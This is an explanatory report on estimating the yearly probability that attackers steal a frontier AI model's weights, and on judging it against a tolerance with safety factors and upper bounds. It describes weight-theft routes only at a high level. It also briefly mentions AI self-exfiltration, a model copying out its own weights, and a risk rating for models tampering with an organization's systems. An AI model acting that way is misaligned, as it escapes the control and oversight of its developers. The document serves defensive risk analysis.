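# Safety factors and upper bounds for judging whether an uncertain AI model theft probability meets a tolerance

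## Comparing a modeled theft probability with a tolerance

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that training adjusts to make the model perform well. For the largest models, they fill terabytes of storage. Anyone with a complete copy of the weights, enough computing power and knowledge of the model's design can run the model. For this reason, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models whose weights they keep secret. These companies and their regulators have to judge how likely it is that someone will steal the weights in the coming year, and whether that probability is low enough.

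The *theft probability* is the chance that a named class of attacker steals a complete copy of a model's weights within one year. The *tolerance* is the highest theft probability the decision-maker will accept. The decision-maker chooses the tolerance, but the theft probability has to be calculated from thin evidence, and an estimate that reflects the uncertainty can span a factor of a hundred. Whether the theft probability is below the tolerance then depends a good deal on how the decision-maker treats that uncertainty.

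### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights are private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organization RAND, estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

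Theft also removes the developer's control. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, but it cannot do this for a copy on someone else's machines. The thief is free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be cautious.

A theft probability as defined here covers one event, the loss of a very large file containing the model's weights, which makes it easier to model than most security questions. It leaves out the loss of the methods and know-how behind AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's approach to these secrets.

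### Attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, searched the literature and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorized code, abusing stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, or bypassing the main defenses through a forgotten, less secure copy. Others exploit the AI software itself, tap isolated networks, or work through suppliers. The remaining categories are physical entry, which ranges from planting a device to a military takeover, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a job candidate inside the company. RAND found evidence that the vast majority of these methods have been used, mostly against targets other than AI companies.

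RAND's list includes distillation, in which an attacker collects a model's outputs and trains a different model on them. According to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI say that China-based companies do this to American models. Distillation produces an imitation without taking the weights, so the definition of theft probability used here excludes it, however much it may harm the developer.

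RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and matched each class with a security level:

| Level | Attacks that a system at this level should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; hackers who spray attacks at no particular target |
| 2 | Most professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
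| 3 | Operations by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible", but that has partly changed. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first revision of a level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. In August 2026, RAND argued in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* that developers can now build level 5 facilities from proven technologies if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Such a facility protects a trained model while it answers queries, but copies that researchers train and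 modify elsewhere need separate protection.

The leading companies are some way below that. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, but its own August risk report had put state attackers who use novel chains of unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, says that reaching a higher level would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access, which could slow the development of new models.

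A theft probability means little without a specified attacker, because the same company may be well under a 2% tolerance for crime syndicates and far over it for a major state. A security level can't substitute for a probability either, because a tolerance of 2% a year has to be compared with an estimate that is also in percent a year. RAND defines its levels by systems that can "likely thwart" a class of attacker, and at level 5 the wording weakens to a system that could plausibly be claimed to do so. These definitions don't specify how likely that is, or over how many attempts.

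### From attack campaigns to a yearly probability

A quantitative theft model splits the problem in two. Write λ (lambda) for the number of serious attack campaigns that the developer expects in a year, and *s* for the chance that any one of them ends with a complete copy in the attacker's hands. Suppose that campaigns arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, and that each has the same chance of success. Successful campaigns then arrive at an average rate of λ*s* a year. By the standard formula for events of this kind (the Poisson distribution), the chance of a year with no successful campaign is exp(−λ*s*). The theft probability is what remains:

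theft probability = 1 − exp(−λ*s*)

When λ*s* is small, the result is almost exactly λ*s*, so multiplying the two inputs is good enough. The exponential matters when attacks are frequent or defenses are weak. For example, twenty campaigns a year, each with a 10% chance of success, give λ*s* = 2, which cannot be a probability. The exponential formula gives 86%.

Comparing a theft probability with a tolerance is a reduced version of a common scheme. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the resulting harm. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each input, and a Monte Carlo simulation draws many random samples from those ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk, which a developer or regulator can compare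 with a risk threshold. A theft model leaves out the harm, so the tolerance has to account for it and should be lower for an AI model that could do more damage if stolen.

Neither input is easy to obtain. RAND's experts scored each attack route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, but those scores don't give *s*. Each score rates a single operation against an average technology company with level 1 security, where success means anything that brings the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft may take several such successes in a row, against much better defenses.

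Defenses in series lower *s* quickly. If an attacker gets through each of two independent layers one time in ten, *s* is 1%. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. But the probabilities multiply this way only if the attacker has to pass every layer, and a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server lets the attacker avoid them all.

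λ is hard to estimate even for common attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to the methodology paper, estimates in three ways how many attacks a criminal ransom group makes in a year. It gets 150 from the group's working capacity, 350 from past successes per member, and 400 from the income the group needs. The last estimate assumes that the group wants about twelve payouts a year, that 10% of attacks succeed technically, and that 30% of those victims pay.

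The last two figures come from dividing a number of successes by an assumed chance of success. If the assumed chance is too high, the estimated number of attacks is too low, and the errors cancel when the two are multiplied. For weight theft, nobody has a count of successes to start from, so errors in λ and *s* do not cancel this way and directly affect the result.

### The example developer

All the calculations below use the same invented developer, with figures made up to keep the arithmetic simple. The figures refer to a single class of attacker, and the arithmetic is the same for any class.

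The developer expects one serious campaign every two years (λ = 0.5) and gives each campaign a 1% chance of success (*s* = 0.01). Then λ*s* = 0.005, so the theft probability is 0.5% a year, or roughly one theft in 200 years if nothing changed. On these figures the developer passes, because the theft probability is a quarter of the 2% annual tolerance.

The developer, however, faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. Even if 0.5% were exactly right, the developer could not say whether a theft would happen next year, just as a gambler who knows that a die is fair cannot say how it will land. The theft probability already expresses this uncertainty. The second is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from not knowing the true value and which better information would reduce. The 0.5% may be wrong, for example because attackers are more interested than the developer believes or because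 its defenses are worse. Epistemic uncertainty can be very large for the strongest attackers. Some of RAND's experts thought the level 3 measures sufficient against everybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The example developer expresses its epistemic uncertainty by putting a probability distribution over the theft probability. The median is 0.5%, and the developer is 95% sure that the true value is no more than ten times that. The distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the theft probability follows a bell curve. Errors are therefore multiplicative, so the true value is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. This suits a quantity calculated by multiplying uncertain inputs.

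The developer's judgment determines the width of the distribution. On a standard bell curve, 95% of the area lies below 1.645, so the spread is σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40. The average of a lognormal distribution is its median times exp(σ²/2), so the average here is 0.5% × 2.66 = 1.33%.

A thousand equally credible versions of the theft model can be lined up from the lowest theft probability to the highest. The *median*, 0.5%, is the value halfway along the line. The *95th percentile*, 5%, has 950 versions below it and 50 above. The *modeled mean*, 1.33%, is the average of all thousand values. It is well over twice the median because a few very high values raise it, while the low ones cannot fall below zero. About 760 versions lie below the mean.

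| Number compared with the 2% tolerance | Value (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% a year | Pass |
| Modeled mean | 1.33% a year | Pass |
| 95th percentile | 5% a year | Fail |

The *verdict* is the outcome of the comparison: pass, fail or undecided. Here it depends only on the rule, because the defenses, attackers and evidence are the same in all three rows. The theft probability is above 2% in about 160 of the thousand versions, so the developer thinks it has roughly a 16% chance of being over its own limit. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that is acceptable, but they should not pick the row after seeing the numbers, because that would let them choose the verdict.

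### Why more data will not soon settle it

Engineers can usually narrow an uncertain estimate by testing. A manufacturer that doubts the strength of a beam, for example, can load fifty of them until they break. But weight theft has almost no record to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no known case that was confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Whether these leaks count depends on how the theft probability defines the attacker, but there are at most two events either way.

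Attackers also look for the weakest point, unlike the loads on a beam. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because different routes often lead to the weights independently. λ and *s* are therefore not fixed. A more capable model draws more campaigns, and a new defense on one route sends attackers to another route or to distillation.

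A theft may also leave no trace, since the thief takes a copy and the original stays in place. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A record with no thefts is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, which is one of several reasons theft models tend to understate the risk.

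### Three ways to respond

A decision-maker who cannot remove the uncertainty can allow for it by multiplying the modeled probability, or dividing the tolerance, by a *safety factor* before comparing the two. This mainly guards against errors that the distribution does not include, such as overlooking an attack route. The example developer's mean of 1.33% meets the tolerance with any factor up to 1.5, but not with a larger one, such as 2. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for a safety margin.

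An *upper bound* is a value that the theft probability is believed, with a stated confidence, not to exceed. If the example developer trusts its distribution, it can use the 95th percentile as a bound and say with 95% confidence that the theft probability is at most 5%. This bound is above the 2% tolerance, so the developer fails to meet the tolerance. The bound doesn't account for anything missing from the model, and its reliability depends on the judgment that set the width of the distribution.

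An analyst can do a sensitivity analysis without a distribution, by changing the inputs to find where the verdict changes. With *s* at 1%, the example developer exceeds its tolerance once λ passes about two campaigns a year, four times the estimate. With λ at 0.5, it exceeds its tolerance once *s* passes about 4%. Even if the security team can't put a probability on two campaigns a year, it may be able to say whether that many would surprise it.

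## Stating the tolerance and what current AI rules say about margins

Before the example developer can compare anything with its 2% tolerance, it has to say what the 2% refers to. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed the risk limits that regulators set in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. They argue that a limit for AI has to name the kind of event it covers, the period, the territory and the chain of causes. For weight theft, the choices are roughly these:

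| Choice | Question | Example developer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Over what time does the probability run? | One year |
| Attacker | Whose attempts count? | One named class |
| Theft | What must the attacker obtain? | A complete copy of the weights |
| Models | One AI model, or any that the developer owns? | One |
| Developers | One company, or the whole industry? | One company |
| Coverage | All theft risk, or only the routes in the theft model? | All theft risk |
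| Margin | Is the number already lower than it need be, out of caution? | No |

### Period and scope

If the decision-maker states a tolerance without its period, a reader can misunderstand it by a factor of ten. If the theft probability is exactly 2% every year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is about 18%, because the chance of no theft is 0.98^10, or 0.817. A tolerance of 2% per decade allows only about 0.2% a year.

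This conversion works only if the yearly probability is constant and known. The example developer's modeled mean is 1.33% a year, which would give 12.5% over ten years if it were a known constant. Averaging the ten-year chance over the developer's whole distribution gives only about 10%, even if the true yearly probability never changes. The average is lower because the highest yearly probabilities in the distribution already make a theft within the decade almost certain, so raising them further would increase the yearly mean but barely change the ten-year chance.

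A tolerance for one class of attacker doesn't limit the risk from the others, so a developer with several tolerances should check their total. Koessler and colleagues write that the US aerospace industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If the example developer's 2% tolerance had to cover criminals, insiders and states together, an equal split would allow 0.67% for each, and the developer's mean of 1.33% for a single class would exceed that.

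The definition of theft also has to settle borderline cases. An attacker might take a compressed copy, or a version saved a few weeks before training ended, and either could be nearly as useful as the finished model. A model might also copy its own weights to an outside server. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, treats this "self-exfiltration" as a serious security breach that a company must report within five days of learning of its model's involvement. The definition of theft probability used here requires an attacker, so it excludes self-exfiltration that happens without one.

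A regulator may care less about any one company's risk than about the chance that at least one company loses the weights of a very capable model. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter assumed its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If each had a yearly theft probability of exactly 2%, and thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be between 10% and 26%. To hold that chance at 2% for ten such companies, the regulator would have to allow each only about 0.2%.

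Thefts may well not be independent, because companies share suppliers and software. A flaw in a shared product makes several thefts in the same year more likely, and the chance of at least one is then lower than it would be if thefts were independent. Similarly, if all of a company's models sit on the same servers, an attacker who can take one can probably take the rest, so the theft probability for the whole collection is hardly higher than for a single model.

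The choice of which risks the tolerance covers affects the comparison most directly. The example developer's 2% tolerance covers all theft risk, including routes that nobody thought of, so the modeled mean of 1.33% leaves 0.67 percentage points for whatever the theft model misses. If the tolerance applied only to modeled risk, that risk could take up the full 2%, but whoever set the tolerance would have to accept a higher true total. NASA sets a threshold for all risk and a separate requirement for known risk.

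### Setting the level, and the margin already inside it

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators choose an acceptable level of risk: looking at risks people already accept, such as driving; copying other industries; and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to copy other industries. This is harder for weight theft because limits in other industries mostly concern deaths or accidents, while a theft harms the public only through what the thief does next. Koessler and colleagues note that the probability of such an intermediate event is usually easier to estimate than that of the final harm, but that the acceptable level is harder to choose.

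One way to choose the tolerance is to work backwards from the acceptable risk of catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe caused by stolen weights, and thinks that one theft in 200 would lead to one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a theft tolerance of 2% per year. For a more dangerous model, where one theft in 20 would lead to catastrophe, the tolerance falls to 0.2%. The calculation shows the reasoning behind the tolerance, though the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe may be as uncertain as the theft probability.

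A cautious regulator might use one in 100 instead of one in 200 and arrive at 1%. The tolerance then contains a margin that nobody can see from the final number alone. Koessler and colleagues recommend this kind of caution, with a lower limit where wrongly accepting a risk matters more than wrongly rejecting one, and a larger "margin of safety" for severe and irreversible harm. Weight theft is a good candidate for a larger margin, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

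Some existing limits already include this kind of caution in their formulas. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents becomes a hundred times stricter when the number of deaths rises tenfold. An analyst who added another factor because large accidents are especially bad would count that concern twice.

The same can happen with theft. If a decision-maker would accept a 4% probability but sets the tolerance at 2% out of caution, and the analyst then doubles the modeled probability, the combined safety factor is four. That may be right if the two steps cover different doubts, for example if the lower tolerance allows for a theft doing more damage than expected and the doubling allows for attack routes missing from the model. If both allow for missing routes, they count the same doubt twice. So whoever sets the tolerance should write down which doubts it already covers, and the analyst should apply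 a safety factor only for the rest.

### The European Union's safety margin

The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter deals with "systemic risk", the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. Under Measure 4.1, a company has to say how it will decide whether these risks are acceptable. The company normally defines measurable tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. It then applies these criteria "incorporating a safety margin".

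The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas. The chapter's own examples carry over to theft fairly easily:

- **Sources of risk.** The chapter's example is a model that becomes more capable after the assessment. For theft, such a model would also attract more attack campaigns.
- **Assessments.** Here the examples are tests that fail to bring out all that a model can do, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A theft model has the same weakness if its authors' earlier estimates turned out too low.
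- **Safeguards.** Someone may circumvent, disable or subvert them, as when an attacker finds a spare copy of the weights outside the main defenses.

The mention of historical accuracy is the most useful part for anyone who needs a number, because it bases the margin on a record that analysts can check. If similar estimates have usually been too low, the size of those errors indicates how large the margin should be.

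Commitment 6 applies the same test to theft. Companies must protect their models well enough that the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" are acceptable under the criteria just described, including the margin. They must also name the attackers they mean to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download. For a company that follows the code, the length of this duty sets the number of years over which a yearly tolerance adds up. If the duty lasts three years, a constant tolerance of 2% a year allows a total theft probability of about 6%.

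Under Commitment 6, the risk of harm from theft must be acceptable. The code does not require a theft probability or a theft tolerance, so a company that wants either has to derive it, for example by working backwards as above.

Measure 4.1 also gives no number or formula for the margin, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a safety factor of 1.5, which the example developer passes, or of 2, which it fails, is "appropriate". A company does not need a numerical estimate, because Measure 3.4 also allows risk scores in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". It is hard to say what doubling "moderate" would mean. A company using such a scale could still build in a margin by acting as if the risk were one step higher, but an outsider could not compare that margin with a factor of 2.

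The code relies on disclosure instead. Under Measure 7.2, a company must give the European AI Office, which oversees the most advanced models, a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the example developer, one such condition would be a rise in serious campaigns from one every two years to two a year. The AI Office can compare companies' margins and question any that are small. The public may see much less, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

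DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has adopted similar wording. Its December 2026 policy forbids publishing the weights of its highest-risk models without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the company's red lines, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy concerns deliberate release, after which theft no longer matters, and TechNode reports no figure for the margin.

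### When the estimate straddles the tolerance

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to a usable rule. They were writing about uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task such as making a weapon. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and report the result with a confidence interval, a range that allows for the limited number of participants. Raman and colleagues suggest checking whether the mean, or the upper end of the interval, is below the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend further work with a larger sample to narrow it.

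The example developer can use this overlap rule, although its range comes from judgment rather than a sample. The range runs from 0.05% at the 5th percentile to 5% at the 95th. The 2% tolerance falls inside it, so the verdict is undecided and the developer has to learn more. To lower the 95th percentile to 2% without changing the median, the developer would have to be 95% sure that the true value is at most four times the median. Its current estimate supports only a limit of ten times the median.

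For theft, however, a larger sample is rarely available, so the extra work would have to be security tests, better information about attackers or a more detailed theft model. Even then, the range might still straddle the tolerance. The rule therefore needs a deadline and a default result for cases still undecided by then. Raman and colleagues advise erring on the side of safety when data are scarce, which suggests that the default should be a fail.

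They also want the thresholds themselves to be "highly conservative". For models whose weights the developer plans to publish, for instance, they suggest a capability threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. A developer that followed all of this advice and compared the upper end of its range with an already lowered threshold would have two margins, and would need to check that they cover different uncertainties.

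### What developers have published

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. They found that no company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and that every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance.

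Some frameworks do contain numbers, but these describe how bad an outcome would be. xAI's refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI's counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

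The frameworks are more specific about the security of the weights, but they don't give a probability. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, requires that it be "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organization could obtain the weights. Stelling and colleagues gave this 90%, their highest score for a security threshold stated in words, though SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's security levels and explains why models with particular capabilities need a particular level. Those levels have no probabilities attached, so this isn't a theft tolerance either. OpenAI scored 10% because it declined to say what level of security would be sufficient.

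These scores are somewhat out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework too. The newest versions could therefore include a numerical theft tolerance that these scores don't reflect.

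But more recent evidence supports the same conclusion as the scores. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) found that developers of the most advanced models still mostly decide what is acceptable by what a model can do. For example, OpenAI warned in August that its Astra model might cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is a level of capability (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. This is a serious gap for theft, because the theft probability depends on the attackers and the defenses at least as much as on the model.

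When companies grade a risk directly, they tend to use words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the expected harm from known misalignment (models with aims the company did not intend) as "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that after several security incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models might tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". A reader can tell that the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or rose tenfold, or how far it is from a limit.

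Companies have a legal reason to keep their tolerances vague. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and a numerical tolerance makes a violation easier to prove.

### The case for and against a numerical tolerance

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should state such limits anyway. A risk threshold refers directly to harm, whereas a capability threshold uses the model's abilities as a proxy. Risk thresholds also let a company compare different risks on one scale and spend its safety budget accordingly. A company that has stated a limit has to respond when its estimate exceeds that limit, and setting the limit in advance stops the company from seeing the estimate first and then deciding it is acceptable. The limit doesn't prescribe how to meet it, so companies can replace their safeguards as better ones appear.

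Their main objection to thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. There have been few incidents, and knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers. All of this applies to theft. They also worry that a general-purpose technology has too many effects for anyone to say which ones a limit should cover, but this is less of a problem for theft, which is a single kind of event. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is also hard, though they point out that companies already do this implicitly whenever they release a model.

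Another objection is that a limit gives developers a reason to estimate low. This problem is probably worse for theft than for most risks, because the developer chooses both the inputs and the width of the distribution, and few events will show that its estimate was wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and give each assessor only one step of the estimate. In a theft model, one group could estimate the number of campaigns and another the chance that a campaign succeeds, with neither group knowing how low the product must be to meet the limit.

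On balance, they recommend that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. They think risk thresholds are mainly useful for setting other thresholds that are easier to check. For theft, a developer could use its tolerance to decide which security level a model needs, then have auditors check the controls for that level. Google DeepMind's framework already links capabilities to security levels, but to show that those levels are high enough, it would need a stated tolerance and an estimate of the theft probability at each level.

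## Describing how uncertain the modeled probability is

The example developer's mean of 1.33% and 95th percentile of 5% both depend on the single judgment that there is a 95% chance the true theft probability is at most ten times the median of 0.5%. Before comparing either figure with the 2% tolerance, a regulator would want to know how the developer chose that factor of ten and which uncertainties it covers.

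### Three kinds of epistemic uncertainty

Nuclear engineers have faced this problem for decades, because they have to estimate the probability of reactor accidents that have hardly ever happened. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, explain how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants power plants to handle it. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, and the document is also known as NUREG-1855.) They divide epistemic uncertainty into three kinds:

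| Kind | What is unknown | Example for weight theft | Does the computed range include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The value of an input | Do serious campaigns come every two years or twice a year? | Yes |
| Model | The right structure or formula | Do attackers learn from failed campaigns? | Only if the analyst adds the rival models and weights them |
| Completeness | What the model leaves out | Is there a way in through a supplier that nobody listed? | No |

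Parameter uncertainty is the easiest to handle. The analyst puts a probability distribution on each input and carries it through the calculation.

Model uncertainty arises when several approaches are available and none is clearly better. The formula for the theft probability, for instance, treats campaigns as separate attempts with the same chance of success. But as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, an attacker whose first hundred phishing attempts fail will use those failures to design the next one, so a model that treats the attempts as independent and identical underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. According to Drouin and colleagues, analysts usually choose one model and then check whether a credible alternative would change the answer. Few include several models and weight them by credibility. A plant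 can largely skip this analysis if the field has settled on a consensus model, but weight theft has no such model.

Completeness uncertainty covers known and unknown gaps in the model. If the example developer knows that it has not modeled physical break-ins, it can extend the model or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that break-ins would add too little to matter. It can't do either for a route that nobody has thought of. Drouin and colleagues leave unknown routes to other methods, such as safety margins.

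The 5% is therefore a 95% bound only if the model has the right structure and includes every important route. Murray and colleagues' method for AI risk modeling is the closest existing template for a theft model. Models like theirs normally have a "leak" term for paths the analyst has not modeled. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

The boundary between parameter and model uncertainty is blurred, because a small change to a formula can have the same effect as a change to an input. The classification is still useful because it shows which uncertainties the range already covers, so that a later safety factor doesn't count them twice.

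### Splitting the attack into stages

The method has six steps. Analysts define the attack scenarios, break each one into measurable quantities, and estimate those for attackers who don't use AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how the estimates would change as the scores rise. Finally, they combine the estimates by simulation. Murray and colleagues designed the method for crimes committed with AI's help, but it also suits the theft of AI models, since those attackers use AI too.

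A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations in cybersecurity and modeled nine of them. They divide an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, from reconnaissance to getting data out. They include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack.

It is hard to know how finely to divide an attack into stages. Experts find narrow questions easier, and their answers show where attackers are most likely to fail. But a list of specific stages will miss some paths that an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgment. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could happen. An easy check is to ask for the overall chance of success as well and compare it with the product of the stage probabilities.

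The example developer uses only two stages. The attacker must reach the servers that hold the weights, then copy the weights out before anyone stops the transfer. The developer gives the attacker a 10% chance at each stage, which produces the 1% chance of success per campaign.

### Asking the experts

Because there is so little data on weight theft, the inputs have to come from expert judgment. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For every input, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers with a facilitator and answer again.

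*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports on nine cybersecurity experts who did this for one scenario, a ransom attack on a small company. The researchers had approached 43 experts. Each participant had to provide about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, which took weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts.

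The nine human experts varied a lot in how they handled their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from the others' should usually give a wide range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the best guess's distance from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts' ranges had almost nothing to do with how unusual their views were. These correlations don't measure accuracy, since all nine experts could be far from the truth.

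The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. In a theft model, the unbounded input is λ, the number of campaigns, so experts will probably disagree most about it. The language model's estimates of quantities deserve particular caution. In the scenario that both groups estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower.

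Some answers looked like plain mistakes. One expert, asked how much AI would help attackers, gave a figure that was a third of the one for attackers without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Reviewers can catch such errors if they see the reasoning. In a small test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve estimates they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three.

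### Sampling the inputs

Suppose that the example developer's experts settle on these ranges:

| Input (invented) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious campaigns a year | 0.13 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Chance of reaching the weights | 2.6% | 10% | 38% |
| Chance of copying them out, once there | 2.6% | 10% | 38% |

Each input could be nearly four times its median, or about a quarter of it. A Monte Carlo simulation combines them as follows:

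1. Draw a random value for each input from its distribution, for example 0.8 campaigns, 6% and 15%.
2. Multiply the three values, which here gives 0.72%.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the results from lowest to highest.
4. Read off the median and the 95th percentile, and average all the results for the mean.

This gives a median of 0.5%, a 95th percentile of 5% and a mean of 1.33%. (Putting every draw through the exponential formula would lower the mean to about 1.28%, but the example omits this correction.) The factor of ten between the median and the 95th percentile thus comes from three inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of almost four. Multiplying the three inputs' 95th percentiles would give 0.27 thefts a year, 54 times the median, but the chance of all three inputs being that high is 1 in 8,000 if they are independent.

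The simulation adds random error, which Drouin and colleagues measure by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of draws. In the example, the standard deviation is about 3.3 percentage points, so the error in the mean is about 0.10 points after 1,000 draws and 0.03 after 10,000. Extra draws reduce this error but not the experts' uncertainty.

The shape of the distributions also matters. The example uses lognormal distributions because the arithmetic is easy, but about two draws in a thousand for each stage exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability. Murray and colleagues model probabilities with beta distributions, which always stay between 0 and 100%.

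### When one credential opens both stages

The developer can multiply 10% by 10% because the second figure is the chance that an attacker who has already reached the weights will copy them out. A less careful team might estimate each stage's probability separately, as an average over all attackers, get 10% both times, and multiply those figures.

An example with 1,000 campaigns, again using invented figures, shows the error. In 50 of them, the attacker has stolen an administrator's credential that gives access to the servers and permits large transfers, so all 50 succeed at both stages. For the average success rate to be 10% at each stage, 50 of the other 950 attackers, or about 5%, must also pass it. If the two stages are independent for these 950 attackers, between two and three of them pass both. That makes about 53 successful campaigns in 1,000, while the team's multiplication gives 10.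 At one campaign every two years, the theft probability is 2.6%, which is above the tolerance, instead of 0.5%.

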